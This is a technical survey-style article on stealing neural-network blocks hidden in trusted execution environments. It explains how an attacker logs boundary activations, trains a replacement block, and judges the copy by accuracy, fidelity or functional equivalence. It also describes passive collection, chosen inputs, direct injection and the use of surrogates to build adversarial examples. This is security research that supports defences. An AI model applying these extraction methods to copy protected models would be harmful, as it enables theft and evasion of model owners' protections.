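# Fidelity and Task Accuracy as Success Criteria for Replacement Network Blocks

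## A shielded block and the activations recorded around it

Model stealing means copying a machine-learning model without the right to do so. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Grosse, 2025) describes the best-known version, in which a thief without direct access to the model sends it queries, uses the answers as labels, and trains a substitute on them. In a narrower version, the model runs on the thief's own device and its maker has hidden only part of it. The thief can then keep the readable parts unchanged and needs a substitute only for the hidden part.

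Companies put models on customers' devices for privacy (photos stay on the phone), speed, and the ability to work without a connection, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on mobile phones. But a customer who controls the phone's software can copy the model out of its memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study reporting that most mobile apps do nothing to prevent this. Much of the work on preventing it consists of research prototypes.

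### Layers, activations and secure hardware

A neural network computes its answer in a series of steps called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the products, and applies a non-linear function to the sums, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting list, called an activation, is the next layer's input. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) writes the whole network as a composition, f = softmax ∘ fⁿ ∘ … ∘ f¹, where f¹ acts on the input first and softmax acts last, turning the final scores into probabilities. Real networks also have shortcuts and branches, but the chain describes them fairly well if one divides it only at points that all the data must pass through.

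The weights hold what the company paid for and stay the same for every input. The network computes new activations for each input and normally discards them once the next layer has used them.

Designers hide weights from a device's owner by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that keeps code and data apart from everything else on the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE by three assurances: unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code running there. These parties may include the operating system, anyone with physical access to the hardware, and the administrator, who on an ordinary computer can read everything. TrustZone, the version common on phones, splits the processor into a secure and a non-secure state and blocks non-secure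 software from the secure memory.

These assurances can fail because power use or timing can reveal what a TEE is computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium treats the absence of such side channels as a key assumption. Research on hidden network layers mostly sets side channels aside and studies only leaks through the TEE's ordinary inputs and outputs.

### Why only part of the network goes inside

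Putting the entire network in the TEE, the obvious solution, makes it much slower. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, cite slowdowns of up to 50 times. In their own trial on a desktop computer, three image-recognition networks ran roughly 37 to 76 times faster on an unprotected graphics chip (GPU) than inside Intel's SGX, a TEE on the main processor. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that a processor-based TEE is slower than a GPU at the large matrix multiplications that fill most layers, and that moving data in and out of protected memory takes additional time. Some GPUs have a secure mode, but according to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of these cost about $30,000 in mid-2024, against less than $2,000 for a good consumer card.

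The 50-fold figure is becoming outdated, though. Wang and colleagues ran whole language models inside TrustZone by sharing the device's AI accelerator with the secure side. On their test board, the first piece of text arrived 5 to 28 percent later, on average, than in a comparable unprotected system, and the rest came 1 to 5 percent more slowly. If a similar design becomes available on ordinary phones, there will be much less reason to shield only part of a network.

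Until then, designers have to choose what to shield. Zhang and colleagues sort the proposals into five groups by what they shield: the layers nearest the output, the layers nearest the input, the largest individual weights, randomly chosen middle layers, or only the non-linear steps, with the other layers' weights disguised and left outside. DarkneTZ, as they configured it, shields only the final layer of the network, and Serdab shields only the first four.

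Here, the shielded block is an unbroken run of layers anywhere in the network. This is the simplest layout and also the older one. Li and colleagues found that most designs before 2021 cut the network at a single point, while later ones tend to cut it at many.

### One image, from end to end

The shielded block is called h. The exposed layers before it are the prefix, p, and those after it are the suffix, s. For an input x, the whole network computes s(h(p(x))), applying p first, then h, then s.

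Suppose the network belongs to a skin-cancer app, and x is a photograph of a mole. The prefix runs on the phone's ordinary chips and turns the photograph into a vector a = p(x), perhaps a few thousand numbers long. The app passes a to the TEE, which applies the layers of h and outputs a second vector, b = h(a). The suffix, also running on ordinary chips, turns b into a score for each diagnosis, and the app displays the highest-scoring diagnosis.

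The phone's owner can read the photograph, the weights of p and s, the vector a that enters the block, the vector b that leaves it, and the final scores. The owner cannot read the weights of h or the activations that pass between its layers. The vectors a and b are called the boundary activations. If the block is at the start of the network, there is no prefix and a is the photograph itself; if it is at the end, there is no suffix and b is the network's output.

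Zhang and colleagues assume that a deployed app outputs only its answer and not its confidence scores, and all 24 Android apps they checked behaved that way. But anyone who has b and the weights of the exposed suffix s can compute the scores.

### From recordings to a replacement

Each use of the app produces one pair, (a, h(a)), so ten thousand photographs produce ten thousand pairs. Each pair is a training example, consisting of an input and its target output. Someone who has these pairs can train a new stack of layers, ĥ, to produce the same outputs.

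One way is regression, the prediction of continuous quantities. Training adjusts the weights of ĥ so as to shrink the average squared gap between its output and the recorded one,

(1/n) Σ ‖ĥ(aᵢ) − h(aᵢ)‖²,

where n is the number of pairs. The other usual name is distillation, which means training one network (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The two overlap. Regression on the block's output is already a form of distillation, but a student can also imitate the teacher further along, at the scores that come out of the suffix. In neither case does anyone need to know whether the mole was in fact cancerous, because the original block supplies the answers, mistakes included.

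Li and colleagues distinguish two cases of this risk. If the TEE hides a single linear layer, an observer with enough pairs can solve for its weights. If it hides several layers with non-linear steps between them, the observer can use the pairs to train a model with "a similar functionality". They don't specify how similar, or on which inputs.

The thief puts ĥ in place of h to get a complete network, s(ĥ(p(x))), called the surrogate. The original network is called the victim. In ordinary model stealing, the entire surrogate is new. Here the prefix and suffix are exact copies, so any difference between the surrogate and the victim must come from the block.

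### Designs that mask the boundary

This assumes that a and b cross the boundary in readable form, which they do not in some designs. A common protection is to add a random vector r, called a mask, to an activation a before it leaves the TEE. If the GPU has to apply a linear operation g, it receives a + r and returns g(a + r). Because g is linear, this equals g(a) + g(r), so the TEE subtracts g(r), which it computed beforehand, to recover g(a). If the mask is fresh each time and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number, an observer can learn nothing about a from a + r.

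According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026), ShadowNet, SLIP and TransLinkGuard all mask their activations this way, while Soter sends its activations unmasked and disguises only the weights.

The subtraction fails if g is non-linear. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero gives 0 for −1 and 1 for 1, which add up to 1, but it gives 0 for −1 + 1. An exposed suffix usually contains steps like this, so it needs the unmasked b, and masking is therefore rare where a TEE holds an unbroken run of layers. Among the single-cut designs that Li and colleagues reviewed, only Shredder obscured the vector that crosses the cut. It adds noise, which reduces the sensitive information in the vector but doesn't guarantee secrecy.

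*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also masks the non-linear steps. It transforms every layer so that the outside chips handle only disguised activations throughout the network, but the protected networks take 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones. Recorded pairs are therefore a problem for designs with a readable boundary, of which the simple shielded block is the clearest example.

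### Three kinds of access

What a replacement can learn depends on which pairs its maker can get.

The least demanding arrangement is passive collection, in which the owner uses the app normally and logs the boundary activations. Every a in the log then comes from an ordinary input, and each kind of input appears as often as it does in normal use, so the log covers many clear photographs of moles, few blurred ones, and no pictures of static.

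An owner can also choose the network's inputs, such as static, cartoons, or photographs altered one pixel at a time. This widens the range of a, but every a must still be an output of the prefix. For example, if the prefix ends by replacing negative numbers with zero, no input can produce an a that contains a negative number.

Direct injection removes this limit. The owner skips the prefix, writes a vector of their choice into the memory the TEE reads from, and records the output. This vector can be one that the prefix could never have produced.

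Published threat models, which set out what an attacker can do, seldom limit the attacker to passive collection. The closest example is in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), where an "honest-but-curious" device owner lets the system run as designed and records everything that crosses the boundary. But this owner also queries the model to collect a small set of labelled examples, typically less than 1 percent of the size of the original training set. In the designs the paper studies, the true results of the protected layers stay inside the TEE, so the owner records disguised data rather than clean input-output pairs.

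*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* also uses the phrase "honest-but-curious", for a participant in federated learning, in which many devices train one model together. This participant sends only proper messages but probes a local copy of the model at will. "Honest" here means that the participant does not tamper, though it can still choose its inputs.

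Other papers assume a stronger attacker. Zhang and colleagues allow a limited number of queries, again under 1 percent of the training data, while Mao and colleagues allow any number of queries with any inputs. Saini and colleagues assume the strongest attacker, who can observe, intercept and modify all traffic between the TEE and the GPU, which makes direct injection possible. This is a natural assumption about someone who controls the operating system. Some designs try to detect tampering by repeating a computation or inserting one whose result the TEE already knows, but Li and colleagues found no single-cut design with a formal guarantee of detection.

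Passive collection is thus a modest assumption for this field, and a stronger attacker can do anything a passive one can. Huang and colleagues criticize many attacks on mobile AI for depending on strong assumptions about how the product is deployed, but passive collection avoids this problem.

### What the replacement is for

The simplest use of a surrogate is as a product. It diagnoses moles, and its owner can sell it or run it without paying for it.

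An attacker can also use a surrogate to make adversarial examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes these as inputs that closely resemble an original sample but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. For example, a photograph of a melanoma, altered too slightly for a doctor to notice, might be classified as harmless. Attackers usually search for such a picture using gradients, which measure how the model's scores shift as each pixel changes. A shielded block interrupts that calculation, but the attacker can see every layer of the surrogate. They can search on it for as long as they like, then try the result on the victim model, including the copies on other people's phones.

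Research on defences has covered these two uses very unequally. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found that about a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks and about a quarter with model theft. Half of the defence papers dealt with model theft, and none with adversarial attacks.

What counts as a good copy depends partly on how it will be used. A surrogate may diagnose moles as well as the victim does and still disagree with it on a doctored photograph. Zhang and colleagues recorded three scores for each of their surrogates (accuracy, agreement with the victim, and success at producing adversarial examples) but reported only accuracy in the main text. Someone with a log of boundary activations and a newly trained ĥ also has to decide what counts as a successful replacement before measuring anything.

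## Three standards of success: task accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) supplied the terms that much later research uses when choosing a standard of success. The paper is about ordinary model stealing, but its definitions depend only on how a finished copy compares with its original, so they work just as well for a surrogate that differs from the victim in one block.

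### What each standard measures

The victim's output is f(x) = s(h(p(x))), and the surrogate's is f̂(x) = s(ĥ(p(x))). Each output is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, and the model's answer is the most probable one.

Task accuracy is the probability that the surrogate's answer is correct:

Pr [ answer of f̂(x) = y ], with (x, y) drawn from D_A,

where D_A is the distribution of the task's inputs x together with their correct answers y. For the skin-cancer app, y is the true diagnosis. The victim appears nowhere in this formula. Jagielski and colleagues consider accuracy the easiest goal, since a copy can reach it without matching the victim's mistakes.

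Fidelity is the probability that the two models' outputs are similar:

Pr [ Sim(f̂(x), f(x)) ], with x drawn from D_F,

where Sim is a rule for deciding whether two outputs count as similar, and D_F is whatever distribution of inputs one cares about. Here it is the correct answer that appears nowhere. A phone's owner can measure fidelity on a folder of unlabelled photographs by running both models, but would need the true diagnoses to measure accuracy.

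Functional equivalence requires f̂(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain, so a functionally equivalent copy has 100 percent fidelity on every distribution and under every similarity rule.

If Sim compares only answers, a copy can have perfect fidelity without being functionally equivalent. Suppose a copy is identical to the victim except that it doubles the final scores before the softmax step. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so the copy gives the victim's answer on every input. But where the victim assigns 90 percent probability to one diagnosis out of two, the copy assigns it almost 99 percent.

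Jagielski and colleagues use only that simplest rule, label agreement, under which two outputs are similar if their top answers are the same. Here, fidelity means label agreement unless stated otherwise. Other papers use other rules, so a fidelity of 0.9 means different things in different papers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) studies language models, whose free-text answers rarely match word for word, so it scores how similar the surrogate's and the victim's responses are in meaning. It averages this score over 3,000 prompts and reports it separately from accuracy on six tasks. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses R², a statistic for how closely one set of numbers follows another.

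The choice of D_F, the distribution used to measure agreement, matters at least as much. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), which concerns simple models built to explain complicated ones, points out that this distribution need not be the one used to train the copy. A copy trained on clear photographs of moles might agree with the victim on 98 percent of clear photographs and 70 percent of blurred ones, and both figures would be measures of its fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues suggest the task's own data as the natural choice, but add that someone making adversarial examples would care about slightly altered inputs instead.

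Functional equivalence requires choosing a domain of inputs, but not a distribution over them. A shielded block has at least two candidate domains: all images that could be fed to the network, or all vectors that could be injected directly into the block. The second is larger, so it is the harder test.

### Equivalence with a tolerance

Exact equality is a brittle test for computers, which round their results. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore define a graded version. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if

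Pr [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from S.

The two outputs may differ by at most ε, except on a share δ of inputs, where they may differ by more. If ε and δ are both zero, the outputs must be exactly equal.

To find ε for a δ of one in a billion, Carlini and colleagues draw a billion inputs from S, run both models on all of them and take the largest gap. For their copy of a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights, the gap was about 0.00000001. On a network of the same size, the earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues left a gap of about 28. Both papers call what they do functionally equivalent extraction, and one needs the measured ε to see how different the results are. (Both attacks also depend on choosing the inputs freely, which passive collection rules out.)

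If δ is above zero, this is a kind of fidelity, with "within ε" as the similarity rule and random draws from S as the distribution, so it has the same weakness. If S contains every possible arrangement of pixels, practically all of the billion draws will look like static. Photographs of moles make up far less than a billionth of S, so two networks could in principle pass the test and still disagree about every mole.

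Setting δ to zero closes this gap, but sampling cannot show that the error stays within the limit for every input, and computing the largest error exactly is generally intractable. Carlini and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the error by comparing the two networks' weights layer by layer.

### Why identical weights are too much to ask

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Jagielski and colleagues therefore dismiss the requirement that weights be equal, which they call exact extraction, as "purely a strawman".

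Suppose a neuron receives a number z, computes max(0, 2z − 4) and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight of 3. For z = 5, it contributes 6 × 3 = 18. Multiplying the 2 and the 4 by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten gives a neuron that computes max(0, 20z − 40) and contributes 60 × 0.3 = 18 for the same input. The two versions match for every other z, and any positive factor would work in place of ten.

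Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways. Adding a dead neuron, which never contributes to the output, has no effect either. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which of these versions is the original.

In a shielded block, this freedom applies only to the internals. The replacement has to output the numbers in b in their original order and scale, because the exposed suffix multiplies each one by a particular weight.

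Carlini and colleagues match up the neurons of the two networks and rescale them before comparing weights. This sometimes failed even when the networks' outputs differed by at most 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but a billionth of inputs. They suspect that different weights can give the same function in ways other than reordering and rescaling neurons. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same (ε, δ) definition for networks with a different non-linear step, and it also aligns the neurons before comparing them.

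### When the victim is wrong

Jagielski and colleagues illustrate their standards with a small plot, which *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains in more detail. The plot shows red crosses and blue dots, and a classifier is a straight line meant to separate them. The victim is a blue line that puts two crosses and two dots on the wrong side.

The original model can be pictured as a blue line that separates crosses from dots but puts four points on the wrong side. A functionally equivalent copy is the same line. A green line drawn elsewhere has perfect fidelity on these points if it keeps each one on the same side as the blue line does, including the four misplaced ones. An orange line that separates all the crosses from the dots has perfect task accuracy, but it disagrees with the original on those four points.

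Suppose the victim classifies 16 of 20 points correctly, which is 80 percent accuracy. The green copy has 100 percent fidelity and 80 percent accuracy because it matches the victim on every point, including the four mistakes. The orange copy classifies every point correctly, which gives it 100 percent accuracy but only 80 percent fidelity. No copy can both match the victim and be correct on a point the victim gets wrong, so the two goals conflict unless the victim makes no mistakes.

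The green line also shows that a copy can have a perfect fidelity score and still differ from the victim. None of the 20 test points lie in the strip between the green and blue lines, so the test cannot reveal that the victim and the copy give different answers for every input there.

### How far accuracy determines fidelity

In practice victims are usually right most of the time, which limits how far the two measures can drift apart. The limits follow from simple counting. Let α be the surrogate's accuracy and β the victim's, measured on the same inputs, each with one correct answer. Let c be the share of inputs that both models get right. The inputs then fall into four groups:

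- both right, a share c: the models agree
- only the surrogate right, α − c: they disagree
- only the victim right, β − c: they disagree
- both wrong, 1 − α − β + c: they agree if they make the same mistake

Fidelity is lowest when the models share as few correct answers as possible and never make the same mistake. The overlap c can't be negative, and it can't be less than α + β − 1, because the two sets of correct answers together can't cover more than the whole test. So fidelity is at least max(0, α + β − 1).

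It is highest when c is as large as possible and the models make the same mistake whenever both are wrong. Fidelity is then c + (1 − α − β + c), and c can be no larger than the smaller of the two accuracies. Putting that in gives 1 − |α − β|. Altogether:

max(0, α + β − 1) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |α − β|.

Suppose both models diagnose 90 of 100 moles correctly. If they miss the same ten and give the same wrong diagnoses, they agree on all 100. If they miss the same ten but give different wrong diagnoses, they agree on 90. If they have no missed moles in common, they agree on only 80. Two models with 90 percent accuracy can therefore agree on anywhere from 80 to 100 percent of inputs. At 99 percent accuracy the range is 98 to 100 percent, and at 60 percent accuracy it is 20 to 100 percent.

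On inputs the victim gets right, the surrogate is correct if and only if it agrees with the victim. Fidelity and the surrogate's accuracy can therefore differ only because of inputs the victim gets wrong, so the difference cannot exceed the victim's error rate. On those inputs, repeating the victim's mistake raises the surrogate's fidelity, while correcting it raises the surrogate's accuracy. If fidelity is higher than accuracy, the surrogate repeated more mistakes than it corrected.

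This explains a finding that might otherwise suggest the distinction hardly matters. In *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Shen, He and colleagues (2021) copied networks that classify the items in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They used six datasets and three types of victim network. The correlations between the surrogates' accuracy and their fidelity for the three types were 0.957, 0.988 and 0.959, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. In a harder setting, where the attacker had to guess the graph's links, they were 0.970, 0.991 and 0.967.

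Shen and colleagues correctly attribute this to overlap, because two accurate models share most of their correct answers. In their main results, the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 68 to 95 percent, while the victims' error rates were between 4 and 16 percent. The bounds limit the gap between a surrogate's fidelity and its accuracy to the victim's error rate, so much of the correlation was guaranteed before any surrogate was trained.

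The table compares the measured fidelity with its possible range in five cases. The first two come from Jagielski and colleagues, who copied a classifier of small colour photographs, once with few queries and once with many. All figures are percentages.

| Case | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Possible fidelity | Measured fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, photographs, 250 queries, basic training | 95.8 | 53.4 | 49.1–57.6 | 53.6 |
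| Jagielski and colleagues, photographs, 4,000 queries, improved training | 95.8 | 93.3 | 89.0–97.5 | 94.0 |
| Shen and colleagues, medical papers, least informative output | 90.5 | 74.3 | 64.8–83.8 | 73.3 |
| Shen and colleagues, medical papers, most informative output | 90.9 | 88.1 | 79.0–97.2 | 94.1 |
| Shen and colleagues, shop products, most informative output | 85.6 | 89.0 | 74.6–96.6 | 84.6 |

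The surrogates in the last two rows are almost equally accurate, but the one for medical papers agrees with its victim on 94 percent of inputs and the one for shop products on 85 percent. The medical surrogate's fidelity is 6 points above its accuracy, and its victim errs on 9.1 percent of inputs, so it must have repeated at least about two thirds of the victim's mistakes. The shop surrogate is more accurate than its victim, and its fidelity is below its accuracy, so it corrected more of the victim's mistakes than it repeated, as in the case shown by the orange line.

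Shen and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants a faithful copy may as well aim for an accurate one, partly because checking fidelity takes extra queries that the victim's owner might notice. Accuracy is a reasonable proxy for overall agreement with an accurate victim, but a poor one for agreement on the victim's mistakes, which are a small part of any test. The owner of a phone with a shielded block has little need for a proxy, since the victim runs on that same phone.

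The counting argument applies only to label agreement. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict quantities and measured the fidelity of simpler surrogates by R². Some surrogates matched the network closely but predicted the real data less accurately than a basic linear model fitted directly to that data. The small part of the network's behaviour that these surrogates missed was apparently what made the network more accurate than the linear model.

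### Which standard for which attacker

Jagielski and colleagues tie the choice of standard to the attacker's motive. They distinguish theft, where the attacker wants to use the model without paying for it, from reconnaissance, where the copy is a step towards another attack on the victim. Jagielski and Papernot write that a thief wants high accuracy, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants high fidelity. Someone selling a pirated skin-cancer app would prefer the orange line, since customers don't care whether the app makes the same mistakes as the original. Someone looking for a doctored photograph that fools the original would prefer the green one.

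They introduce this with the words "We propose" and support it with reasoning and the plot, not an experiment. Shen and colleagues then adopted it as a premise and used it to define their two types of attacker. It is plausible, but the part about theft is stronger. A stolen product has to do the original's job, and accuracy roughly measures whether it does, provided the test images resemble the customers' photographs.

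The reconnaissance half is less clear. Adversarial examples tend to lie just across a decision boundary, so they may well fall into the empty strip between the green line and the blue one, where high fidelity on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee agreement. Jagielski and colleagues allow for this by saying that such an attacker would care about fidelity on altered inputs, but most papers report a different number. It is also unclear how much fidelity the attacker needs, since one doctored photograph that works may be enough, and a rather poor copy might supply it. The proposal therefore needs testing against evidence on copied products and, separately, on adversarial examples that carry over from the copy to the original.

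Other kinds of reconnaissance have different requirements. An attacker who wants to find out whether a particular person's photograph was in the training data benefits from a copy that also reproduces the victim model's confidence, which label agreement doesn't measure. A functionally equivalent copy would work for all of these attackers, but few of them need one.

### Comparing one result with another

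Even with agreed definitions, published results are hard to compare because papers report different measures. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and checked which reported accuracy, fidelity and transferability (the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the original). No measure appeared in all 47 papers. Accuracy was the most common, and fidelity was often missing.

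They recommend always reporting the victim's accuracy alongside the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity. A surrogate with 85 percent accuracy is an excellent copy of a victim with 86 percent but a mediocre copy of one with 99 percent. With all three numbers, a reader can also apply the bounds above. They add that two attacks are comparable only on the same test data, and that researchers should keep a standard test set intact rather than use part of it for the attack.

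Transferability scores are even harder to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 papers that gave enough detail for a comparison, and the largest change these papers allowed to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger changes fool models more easily, so the size of the change may affect the score more than the quality of the copy does. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore consider the published scores useless for ranking attacks.

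Their strictest rule is to compare only attacks that assume the same knowledge. They classify that knowledge by the attacker's data, the kind of output the attacker sees, and whether the attacker uses the victim's architecture, which gives 24 combinations. The most common combination contains at most 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter of the combinations contain none. None of the 24 describes someone who already has exact copies of the prefix and suffix and a log of the vectors between them. A surrogate that keeps most of the victim's layers starts with a large advantage, so scores from ordinary model stealing are at best a loose guide to what a replacement block can achieve.

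### Stronger words than the measurements support

Many papers use "fidelity" and "functional equivalence" more loosely than the terms' inventors did. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) presents a defence for networks split between a TEE and a GPU. It describes the attacker's goal as "a functionally equivalent clone" and elsewhere refers to a "high-fidelity clone", but it defines security by the accuracy an attacker can recover. Its main result is that stealing accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. This is good evidence that an attacker can't make a usable pirated copy, but it doesn't measure functional equivalence, or even agreement with the original model.

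*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) sets out to evaluate the "fidelity" of an attack but reports classification accuracies of 88.81 percent for the original models and about 88.80 percent for the recovered ones. By the bounds above, those accuracies are compatible with any level of agreement from about 78 percent to almost 100 percent, though the recovered models may well be nearly identical to the originals.

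The definitions sometimes overlap. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines "extraction accuracy" as how accurately the copy mimics the victim's predictions on a test set, which is fidelity, and then lists fidelity as a separate measure. Oliynyk and colleagues note that researchers also cause confusion by using the same measure, fidelity, for both fidelity extraction and functional equivalence. Both would produce a score of 100 percent on a test set.

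Research on partly shielded networks mostly avoids the terms "fidelity" and "functional equivalence" and measures only task accuracy, the weakest of the three standards. *TensorShield* (2025), for example, scores model stealing by the surrogate's accuracy on the victim's original task, and describes the thief's ideal as a model with "very similar performance". This choice is consistent if the concern is piracy, but it doesn't show whether adversarial examples would transfer from the surrogate to the original.

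## Matching the block's output and preserving the network's answer

While a replacement block trains, researchers usually monitor the distance between its output, ĥ(a), and the original block's output, h(a). This distance measures only the block's error, so it is not one of the three standards. Task accuracy and fidelity describe the whole network, including the suffix that processes the block's output. With some suffixes, a large error in the block's output has little effect on the network's output, while a small error in a different direction has a large effect.

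### How a block error reaches the answer

Suppose the block in the skin-cancer app outputs two numbers, b₁ and b₂, and the suffix uses only b₁. The suffix gives "melanoma" the score b₁ and "harmless" the score −b₁, so the answer depends only on the sign of b₁.

For one mole, the original block outputs (0.1, 4), and the app classifies the mole as melanoma. A replacement that outputs (0.1, 14) is off by 10 but leads to the same classification. One that outputs (−0.1, 4) is off by only 0.2, but the app then classifies the melanoma as harmless. In a clearer case, such as (3, 4), an error of 0.2 would not change the classification. Regression penalises the squared error, so it treats the error of 10 as 2,500 times worse than the error of 0.2.

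A small block error is therefore not necessary for the right answer, and "small" alone is not sufficient either. How small it has to be depends on the suffix and on how close the decision was. The suffix's part is a limit on amplification:

‖s(h(a)) − s(ĥ(a))‖ ≤ L ‖h(a) − ĥ(a)‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Here s gives the scores just before softmax, which rank the answers in the same order as the probabilities. L, the suffix's Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the suffix can stretch the distance between two vectors. If L is 3, a block error of 0.5 moves the scores by at most 1.5.

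The closeness of the decision is the margin m, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The answer changes only if another score catches up with the top one. If the scores move by a total distance d, the gap between any two of them shrinks by at most √2 · d, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. So the answer cannot change as long as

‖h(a) − ĥ(a)‖ < m / (√2 L).

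With L = 3 and a margin of 6, no block error below about 1.4 can change the answer. In the two-number example, L is √2 and the margin is twice the size of b₁, so the error must be smaller than the size of b₁ to meet the condition. For the first mole, that guarantees the answer only for errors below 0.1. The error of 0.2 is above this limit and flips the answer. The error of 10 is also above it but leaves the answer unchanged, because the limit is set for the worst direction and this error points in one that doesn't affect the answer.

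The guarantee is usually too cautious to be very useful for a deep suffix. A simple way to bound L is to multiply the bounds for the separate layers. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024, and a margin of 6 then covers only errors below about 0.004, even though few real errors would double at every layer.

The condition also applies to each activation separately, while the error reported in training is an average. Over 10,000 recorded pairs, a mean squared error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.1 on every pair, or an error of 10 on one pair and none on the rest.

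### Three training objectives

Someone training a replacement can aim at the block's output or at the network's, and in the second case can also let the exposed layers change:

- **Match the block's outputs.** Training shrinks the gap between ĥ(a) and h(a), and the suffix plays no part.
- **Match the network's outputs, with the exposed layers fixed.** Training shrinks the gap between s(ĥ(a)) and s(h(a)). It adjusts only ĥ, but it measures the error after the suffix, so errors that the suffix ignores cost nothing.
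- **Match the network's outputs while retraining the exposed layers.** Training shrinks the gap between s′(ĥ(p′(x))) and s(h(p(x))), where p′ and s′ start as copies of the prefix and suffix and then change along with ĥ.

Retraining lets the exposed layers compensate for a wrong block. If ĥ outputs twice what it should, s′ can halve the weights applied to that output, and every answer will still be right. The surrogate is then an excellent copy of the victim, although ĥ is a poor copy of h and might fail if placed before the original suffix. After retraining, a disagreement between surrogate and victim also no longer has to come from the block.

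A perfect copy of h satisfies all three objectives. A replacement can do well on one and poorly on another only when it copies h imperfectly, because it is too simple, has too little training data or is trained too briefly. Research on model stitching, which joins the first half of one trained network to the second half of another, shows how much performance on the objectives can differ.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, took pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. They joined the first half of one network to the second half of the other with a single linear layer, which translated the first network's activations into the second's. They fitted this layer in two ways. Direct matching, which corresponds to the first objective above, brings the translated activations as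 close as possible to the second network's own. Task loss matching, which corresponds to the second, trains the layer through the frozen second half to reproduce the second network's outputs. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, task loss matching reached nearly the second network's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several.

Csiszárik and colleagues also started task loss matching from the best direct match and tracked both measures. The network's performance improved while the fit between the activations got worse. The fit could only get worse, since it started at its best possible value, but the improvement in performance shows that the best direct match had not given the best possible performance. They write that least squares, the method behind the direct match, is "ignorant of the decision boundaries". In another experiment, they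 stitched a network to itself and trained the joining layer to make the activations less similar. A standard similarity score, which is 1 for identical activations, fell below 0.7, but the accuracy hardly changed.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained detectors to tell a layer's genuine activations from those the joining layer produces in such cases. After task loss matching, the detectors could usually separate the two completely, even though most of the stitched networks were highly accurate. The joining layer had produced vectors that the second half would not normally receive but still classified correctly. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and began training with a joining layer that left the activations unchanged, which was already a perfect solution. With direct matching, the highly accurate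 networks also had activations that looked genuine.

A linear joining layer is much simpler than a replacement block with the original's full design, and the detector experiments used only small photographs. These studies show that a network can give right answers from wrong activations, but not how often a full replacement block would produce such activations.

### Errors of equal size that do unequal damage

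Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have measured something similar in language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from that description. The rebuilt activation is never exact, so putting it back into the running model is like inserting a block that should change nothing but makes a small error.

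*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeats an analysis by Gurnee on GPT-2. It replaces the true activation with either the autoencoder's reconstruction or a point the same distance away in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities significantly more than the random point did.

Part of this difference comes from the choice of random direction. Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a uniformly random direction doesn't reflect this. Random errors that followed the activations' pattern of variation did damage closer to that of the reconstruction, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same. The results varied considerably from layer to layer. So the reconstructions may not be unusually harmful, but an error's size alone is a poor guide to its effect.

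*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a result more favourable to reconstructions. Its experiment moves an activation towards a target in small steps and records the step at which the model's output changes fastest. On average, this was around step 41 for both genuine activations and reconstructions, and around step 52 for random targets. By this test, the model responds to reconstructions much as it does to its own activations, but the test doesn't measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

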